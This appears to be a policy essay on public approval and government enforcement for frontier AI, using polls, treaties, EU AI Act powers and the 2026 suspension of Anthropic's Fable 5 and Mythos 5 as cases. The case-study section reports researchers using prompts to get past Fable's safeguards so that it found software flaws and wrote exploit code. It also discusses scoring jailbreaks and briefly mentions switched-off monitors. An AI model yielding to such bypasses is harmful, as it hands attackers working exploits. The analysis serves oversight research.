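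In February 2014, EU governments considered an insect-resistant maize called 1507, on which the food safety authority had already given a favourable opinion. Nineteen governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained, including Germany. Under the voting weights of the time, the 19 opponents fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it, so the decision fell to the European Commission. The Commission said the law obliged it to approve the maize but put off doing so. Governments deadlocked over the same crop again in 2017.

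The European Commission acknowledged in 2015 that it had been authorising genetically modified food and feed for over a decade without the support of a qualified majority of member states. The approvals had stronger scientific support than political support. Governments could vote against a product, let the Commission approve it and tell voters that Brussels was responsible. An AI law that relies on a vote should specify who decides after a deadlock and require that body to defend its decision in public.

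The EU eventually compromised by letting each country ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops on its own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without disputing the safety assessment. More than half the member states did so. National bans work tolerably for crops because a field stays in one country, but they would do little to restrict an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

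Austria held a referendum on whether to start a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the question to voters on 5 November 1978, and 50.5% said no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Turnout was 64%, so about 32% of the electorate voted to keep the plant closed, and it stayed closed.

The result is poor evidence of what Austrians thought about nuclear safety. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed, and won his largest majority the following year. Everyone still obeyed the vote: Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the Zwentendorf plant never produced nuclear power.

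Austria would have saved a great deal of money by voting before it built the nuclear plant. An AI developer that has spent billions on training a model will also press hard for permission to use it. This favours a public decision before training, although voters would then know less about the model than Austrians knew about their reactor.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 contains the clearest demand for approval by society. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only with broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and with strong public buy-in. By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

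Its supporters disagree about how much they are asking for. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says he signed to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence would learn how many others do too. He doesn't read it as a call to pause ordinary AI work. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

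Dean Ball, who had worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, made the most substantial objection. Zvi reports that Ball thinks a prohibition would fail without global coordination, and that the body needed to coordinate it would have essentially unchecked power. Ball also couldn't see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". In an interview with Wiblin, he argued for layered technical defences and private governance instead of heavy regulation. Zvi replies that there are options besides a world authority and a race, and that Ball's position amounts to building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible.

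Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* objects that a prohibition would leave the world without a friendly superintelligence to defend it against hostile ones. This objection is persuasive only if someone can reliably build a friendly one, which scientists would have to establish to meet the first condition.

A reader commenting on Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few have. Genetically modified maize had favourable safety opinions without public support, and mobile phones spread without anyone asking for a vote. Whether these precedents apply to superintelligence depends on whether it could plausibly kill everyone, which most inventions could not.

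### Who would declare a scientific consensus

The Statement does not specify who would declare that either condition has been met. Since the prohibition continues until someone does, the person or body with that authority would hold most of the power.

The obvious way to measure consensus is to survey researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. By that measure there was plainly no consensus on safety. A consensus, if one comes, will be harder to recognise, because the survey result depends on who counts as a scientist.

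If 80% of 600 researchers at AI companies and 40% of 400 researchers elsewhere think a project is safe, overall agreement is 64%. If the organisers exclude company employees, it falls to 40%, and if they invite another 1,000 from the companies, it rises to 72%. Excluding industry would remove many of the people who have worked with the latest models. It would be better to fix the list of respondents before the developer publishes its evidence, report the two groups separately and require a high level of agreement in both.

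An expert panel could examine the evidence more carefully than respondents to a questionnaire. The 40-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 informs governments and does not issue licenses. If a very valuable product needed such a panel's approval, governments and companies would fight over the appointments.

The Statement requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely. A later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the demand but requires consensus only that it *can* be. The difference matters because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company under commercial pressure would follow it. The Statement's wording requires predicting how people will behave, on which AI researchers have no particular expertise.

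### Measuring public buy-in

One definition of buy-in comes from a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults just before the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) counted people as bought in if they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. It counted them as not bought in if they wanted no development, or none until someone confirmed the technology was controllable and safe. For superhuman AI, 64% were not bought in, 16% were ambiguous and 16% were bought in.

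Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the 64% as a strong consensus. That figure combines the 30% who said never with the roughly 34% who would wait for proof of safety. If scientists supplied that proof and persuaded all of the 34%, adding the 16% already bought in would bring support to half the population. Going much higher would require winning over the ambiguous group or people who had said never. The second condition, public buy-in, might therefore fail even if the first, proof of safety, were met.

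The survey also shows how unreliable the measure is. For AI at the level of a human expert, the bought-in group is just under 10% in the summary but 17% on a later page. Respondents preferred "regulation like software" to an immediate pause, although most software reaches customers without official review.

Polls about review before release have more consistent results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* surveyed US adults.

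| Pollster | What it asked | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | A formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute | Support or oppose federal testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
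| Verasight | Support or oppose independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | About 11% |

The question on national security testing got the lowest support of these. The AI Policy Institute's published questionnaire (2026) includes a question on such tests that describes existing cooperation between the government and major AI companies and lists cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as possible dangers. Verasight's higher figures may be partly due to its format. Its answers on a related question add up to 100% without a "not sure" option, while 13% to 20% of the other pollster's respondents were unsure about most forms of oversight. Verasight also found 80% support for letting the federal government block a risky system, which is closer to approval than a review is.

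Public support for banning more powerful AI systems depends on the alternative a poll offers. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. A government could truthfully report either figure as the public's view of a ban. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) shows the same effect in Australia, where the most popular answer was a balance between safety and innovation, but 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones once the pollsters removed the middle option.

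Public opinion can also change quickly. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If buy-in meant more favourable than unfavourable answers, the public would have withheld it in September and given it in October, during a series of alarming incidents.

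Polls differ on which generation worries more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions differed, and the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels. Its margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for how these volunteers differ from everyone else.

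The companies have an interest in the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Zvi, remembers colleagues saying they needed to sell the public on advanced AI or people wouldn't let them build it. Persuasion is legitimate in a democracy, but a developer would have far more money for it than its critics. A fairer test of strong buy-in would set the question years ahead, limit campaign spending and require, say, 60% approval in two votes a year apart.

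The broad direction of opinion is still fairly clear. The AP-NORC poll found that 64% think AI is developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, and want companies and government to share responsibility. They are less sure which level of government should lead on regulation. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, but a third didn't know. These polls support giving some public body the power to review models, but don't show whether the public would approve or refuse any particular one.

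### What happened when people deliberated

Polls mostly record what people think before they have looked into a question. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to correct for this by giving 1,202 adults from online panels a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had checked. According to its report, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, participants found the argument that regulation could harm innovation fairly convincing, but majorities in both parties still supported all five domestic proposals from Congress that they considered. However, they answered alone and didn't have to defend their views to anyone who disagreed. More than a year later, Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI.

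In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers then trained an experimental model on the most widely supported rules. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own rules and performed about as well in language and maths. Anthropic kept its own rules for its products, though in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

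Belgium came closer to holding a citizens' assembly in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss what they wanted from European AI policy. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel was too late to influence it.

None of these participants could block a release, and the organisers were free to ignore them. Before drafting the law, a legislature that wanted to give an assembly more influence could ask it to recommend a tolerable level of risk, and bind itself to vote on that recommendation within three months.

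### When one country's approval exposes others

Austrians voted to keep their country's reactor closed, but fallout from Chernobyl still reached them in 1986. A national vote offers even less protection from AI, because people can copy a model across a border in minutes.

Suppose ten countries review models separately, and each catches 80% of dangerous ones, as in the earlier cost calculation. If a single approval is enough to put the weights online, and the countries' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one country approves a dangerous model is:

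1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Giving every country a veto would fix that but block more safe models. If each of the ten countries wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, at least one would block a safe model 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real regulators would share evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so both figures are too high, but developers could also apply first wherever they expected the easiest review.

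Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's approvals. This saves money, since a developer facing 30 separate reviews at $5 million each would pay $150 million. However, one regulator's errors can then affect every country that accepts its approvals. Aviation authorities around the world had relied heavily on American certification of the 737 MAX, and after the crashes the European agency insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. Countries could recognise one another's test results and still decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

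Shared minimum standards require less trust. Countries might agree on which tests to run and how long reviewers get, while each keeps its own veto. The standards protect everyone only if the most lenient country follows them. Voters are also less enthusiastic about shared standards than about domestic rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it.

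Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have drafted a treaty to implement the Statement's prohibition. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end H100-type chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The cap on training runs would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about four times the maximum.

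Proponents of a treaty to pause AI development argue that it has to be global because a US pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the US and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years. They concede that their plan would give up useful technology, end America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

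An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Those two countries have about a fifth of the world's people. The governments of the other four fifths would have no seat at first, and China's citizens cannot vote their government out. The arrangement may reflect who can stop AI development, but it is a weak form of approval by society.

Foreigners can also lose out when a powerful country restricts an AI model. The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using them, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. People abroad had no more say in that restriction than in the original release.

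World leaders called for restraint at the UN in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" the same week, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, with another exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the Super Intelligence Dialogue simply an AI dialogue.

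An incident channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's hospitals and the victim mistook it for an act of war. But the channel works after something has gone wrong, and it gives neither government a say in what the other approves. An opinion article in Common Dreams complains that Washington has not offered Beijing a verifiable agreement on frontier AI, and quotes Trump as saying that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to its rival. Inspectors would need much of that access to check a shared limit on training.

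## Enforcing a decision and allowing appeal

Suppose the health regulator orders the ambulance service to go back to the ranking instructions it used before March, and the service ignores the order. The regulator needs a way to enforce the order, and the service needs a way to appeal if the order was a mistake. The table lists the main enforcement tools from mildest to strongest.

| Tool | Legal power it needs | Information it needs |
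|---|---|---|
| Publication | Permission to name a company and publish findings it would rather keep private | A finding that would survive a challenge |
| Corrective order | Power to require a specific change by a set date | What caused the fault, and which version is running |
| Fine | A defined offence, a maximum and a procedure | Proof of the breach, and often of intent or negligence |
| Exclusion from the market | Power to ban sales and order a recall | Every product and reseller through which the model reaches customers |
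| Stop order | Power to halt training, internal use or release, immediately if necessary | Where each copy runs, and who would suffer if it stopped |
| Denial of chips or cloud computing | Power over the developer's suppliers | Who controls each customer account, and what chips the developer already owns |
| Personal liability | An offence that applies to individual managers | What each manager knew and approved, and when |

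Publication costs very little and works best on companies whose customers can go elsewhere. It does less for people who never chose the product, such as someone whose emergency call went to the bottom of the queue.

A corrective order has to be specific. The regulator can check from the log whether the service restored version 30 by noon on Friday, but not whether it "improved fairness".

Withdrawing a model is hard because customers may reach it through a cloud reseller, a coding tool or a model name that always points to the newest version. After the US government restricted two models in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for all such connections. The provider's deployment records would show its direct customers, but resellers hold the records of the rest.

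To deny a developer computing power, a government has to give orders to the developer's suppliers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department has blocked sales of advanced chips to China by writing to individual companies. The department's power over remote computing is less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Cutting off computing power disrupts a developer's safe models as well as the dangerous one, and it doesn't affect chips the developer already owns.

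Personal liability has a precedent in accounting. Since 2002, an American chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts has risked up to ten years in prison. A similar law for AI could cover a manager who signs a safety case she knows to be false. The approvals and waivers in the audit trail would be important evidence against her, so managers would have a reason to keep their doubts out of the trail. Making it an offence to omit a required entry would partly offset this incentive.

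### The EU's powers so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's market access.

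The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with turnover below €500 million. For a provider with turnover of €50 million, that maximum would be 30% of turnover.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading answers, refused access to a model or failed to take a measure the Commission requested. The maximum fine is the same for all of these, so a provider that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model risks no larger a fine than one that gives a misleading answer.

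Providers have fairly strong procedural rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, officials must share their preliminary findings and hear the provider before they fine it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. More detailed rules that took effect on 10 August cover access to the case file, the choice of outside experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft of these rules also provided for interim measures in urgent cases and for access to source code and model weights.

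The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and the training-data summaries they had failed to publish. Other requests, sent to developers including some of the most advanced, covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes such requests to model providers as legally binding.

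By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter asking EU leaders in the European Council to ensure that evaluations, market removal and fines follow the Commission's questions. The Commission appears not to have gone beyond questions by early December.

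Four months is not long for a regulator that has to give companies a fair hearing. The letter's more serious complaint is that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Faster fines would not help much if the Commission couldn't tell which declarations were false.

### When breaking the rules pays

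Take a firm with $40 billion in annual turnover. A 3% fine would be $1.2 billion. If the firm thinks it has a 25% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of a violation is:

0.25 × $1.2 billion = $300 million

A violation worth $500 million to the firm, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, would still leave it $200 million better off on average. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of detection is above 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 42%.

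The next table shows what changes the firm's decision, assuming the model earns $30 million a day in profit. At that rate, a 60-day stop order costs the firm $1.8 billion.

| Enforcement | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected cost | Average result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% fine | 25% | $1.2 billion | $300 million | Gains $200 million |
| 1% fine | 25% | $400 million | $100 million | Gains $400 million |
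| 3% fine, better logs | 50% | $1.2 billion | $600 million | Loses $100 million |
| 3% fine and stop order | 25% | $3 billion | $750 million | Loses $250 million |
| 3% fine, stop order, better logs | 50% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | Loses $1 billion |

Better logs can double the chance of detection only if someone compares them with outside records, because a firm planning a violation won't volunteer the evidence. The expected cost also depends on the chance that the firm pays the fine, not just the chance that it gets caught. If courts overturned half of all fines, the expected cost in the first row would fall to $150 million.

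A stop order takes effect immediately, while a company can delay a fine with years of appeals. But the 60-day order in this example would cost an innocent firm $1.8 billion, 50% more than the maximum fine. A government that wants such a strong deterrent therefore needs a quick way to correct its mistakes.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that blocked most help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

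On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from accessing either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of it.

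The two sides disagree about what happened earlier that day. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic's "recklessness" and says the company did not take requests for a fix seriously. A source close to Anthropic says that officials initially asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving details, and that it never refused to fix anything. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading.

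Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again on 26 June. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. Fox could not establish which changes had persuaded the government.

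The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists three conditions that Anthropic agreed to: look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

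Whether there was an emergency is still disputed. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also reported that government researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. These are the company's claims about a product it wanted to sell again, and the Commerce Department had not published an assessment that would let outsiders check them against the government's evidence.

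Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order followed a risk evaluation, not a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown explains the two legal powers that the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence when its exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation.

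The second power was an odd basis for a worldwide ban, because it concerns military intelligence in named countries. The order required a licence for every foreigner, including, for example, a Canadian nurse asking Fable about a spreadsheet.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users get answers to their prompts but never see the weights or source code. The government could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, but the export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the ban on releasing technology to foreigners in the US, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

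Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, and strongest for the weights themselves. He argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law went that far.

No court answered the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable, asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The company dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In an earlier dispute over arms-export licences, the D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, dismissed an appeal as moot because the State Department had ended the policy at issue.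 A department can therefore impose a costly order, withdraw it before a judge rules and keep the power to issue it again.

### Cato's criticism and the case for speed

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes any FDA-style agency for AI but considers the June process worse than formal licensing in some ways. An agency authorised by Congress would have to publish its reasons, hear objections and act within legal limits. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, under unpublished standards and with no clear route of appeal. Cato also warns that an administration with such loose powers can punish companies it dislikes.

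That suspicion had some basis. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that could have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. In Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, denied any connection. Without written reasons for the order, both explanations are hard to test.

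There is still a good case for letting the government act quickly. Someone who learns how to bypass a model's safeguards can share the method worldwide within hours, but writing a new regulation can take months. Publishing the full evidence might also show attackers the method or reveal how the government learned of a threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal", so the episode may encourage them to cooperate with voluntary reviews.

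The need for speed justifies acting before a full hearing, but it doesn't justify refusing to explain the decision afterwards. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement on one company. If companies can't rely on a promise that a scheme is voluntary, they have less reason to report problems to officials early.

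### Safeguards for a stop power

An authority should publish in advance what would justify a stop order. After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a way to score jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June technique would score low on the first criterion. A regulator could use similar criteria but should set the cut-off itself, since the companies drafting the criteria would have to obey the orders.

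The authority should give written reasons with the order, or within 24 hours at the latest. The reasons should identify the danger, the evidence and what the developer must do to end the suspension. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* asked the Commerce Department for public guidance on much the same points, and on whether other models might have similar weaknesses. If a competitor's model could do the same thing, the authority would have to explain why it suspended only one.

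Both sides need deadlines. An order could lapse after 14 days unless the authority renewed it with new findings, and the authority could have five days to answer a proposed fix. Otherwise, a developer that had solved the problem might lose $30 million a day while waiting for an answer.

A court should be able to review the facts behind an order as well as the authority's legal power to issue it. US export law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so challengers are mostly limited to constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. A law on AI stop orders should remove that exemption and let the court finish a case after the authority withdraws an order that it could issue again. Customers should also be able to sue. In June, a customer went to court over the order while Anthropic negotiated with officials whose goodwill it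 needed.

The order should normally stay in force during an appeal. Otherwise, a developer could keep a dangerous model on sale just by appealing. A judge could suspend the order if the evidence for it looked weak.

Classified evidence makes appeals harder but not impossible. The judge could read all of it, and a lawyer with security clearance could challenge it for the developer, as special advocates do in British courts. But such a lawyer usually can't ask the company's engineers whether a claimed exploit works. The government should therefore give the developer the technical details and keep only its sources secret. The developer already has the model, so hiding the flaw from the people who have to fix it would achieve little.

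### Acting first or asking a judge first

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ on whether an official needs a judge's permission before stopping a model. Anthropic's draft also bars every other federal official from suspending a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that an independent evaluator that found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its draft, which would have prevented the June order.

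The better arrangement depends partly on how often alarms are real and how quickly courts work. Suppose a judge needs two days to approve an order, a real danger causes $1 billion of expected harm a day, and a mistaken order costs $30 million a day. If the official acts first, a real alarm causes two fewer days of harm, but a false one costs the firm money until a court lifts the order. If that takes 14 days and *q* is the share of alarms that are real, acting first is better when, in millions of dollars:

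*q* × 2 × 1,000 > (1 − *q*) × 14 × 30

*q* > 17%

If the court reviews the order within three days, the threshold falls to about 4%, so a fast review strengthens the case for letting officials act first. The calculation assumes that the judge always recognises a false alarm, and it leaves out losses to customers. Those losses may be large, since nearly 80 security experts complained in June that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

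Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance without a court order but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar law for AI could let an official stop a model for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Prior approval would be enough for slower dangers, such as a planned release that officials had known about for weeks.

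### Cases that orders can't easily reach

**Released weights.** A government can order websites to remove a model and cloud companies to stop running it, which would inconvenience casual users but leave private copies running. Other models may also have the same capability. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese developer that the Commerce Department can't easily regulate. Once weights are public, officials can do little more than warn the owners of vulnerable software and prosecute misuse. They can't reverse the release, so the penalty for releasing weights without permission has to deter developers beforehand. Personal liability may be especially useful, because a start-up with no money has little to fear from a fine.

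**Foreign developers.** The EU's main leverage over American companies is access to its market. If Europe provided a tenth of the $40 billion firm's sales, the maximum fine would equal 30% of a year's European revenue. The firm might pay that to stay, but a developer with no European sales or property could ignore a fine. Foreign governments can also retaliate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Shared evidence from several governments would make it harder to dismiss a fine as protectionism.

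If a developer secretly uses a model only internally, there are no customers to complain about it. The AI Act's preamble also exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether this covers a model that writes code for its successor. The power to order a stop should expressly cover internal use, and the authority needs to be able to inspect the developer's premises. Checks on training and chip use could reveal that something undeclared was running, but they are not yet reliable enough to depend on.

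The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that, according to US officials and company executives in June, the Pentagon and other agencies were still using the restricted Anthropic models. There may have been good defensive reasons for that, but a government that keeps using a model it has withdrawn from the public is regulating a product it also uses. An exemption also gives developers a reason to move risky work under a defence contract.

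Armed forces can have their own approval gates. A 2023 Pentagon directive required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy defence secretary could waive this in urgent cases. An inspector with security clearance could check those approvals and report to a legislative committee. The committee could publish the number of waivers without describing the weapons, but other countries would have to trust that the number was accurate.

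### What whistleblowers add

Employees may know about a violation that no outside test would reveal. Suppose 20 people know that the $40 billion firm has broken the rules, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Combined with the existing 25% chance of detection, this gives a total of 59%. The expected fine rises to about $710 million, so the $500 million violation no longer pays. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the total falls to 39% and the violation pays again. In practice, people influence one another's decisions to report, and a firm can tell fewer people about the violation. But limiting the secret to five engineers makes a large project harder to run.

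The EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove it had another reason. California's frontier-model law also protects employees, but much of its protection covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw that someone had switched off a monitor might have to rely on more general laws. AI laws should protect all staff, including contractors, and should override confidentiality agreements for reports to an authorised regulator.

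Money may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Even 10% of the $1.2 billion fine would be $120 million, enough to make up for a lost career but also to attract weak or invented claims. A regulator with access to the audit trail could quickly check a report that a manager had waived a test on a particular date.

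The same trail can endanger the person who made the report. If only three people opened the entry for that waiver and the regulator requests the waiver a week later, the company can narrow its suspects to those three. The regulator should instead request every waiver from that quarter.
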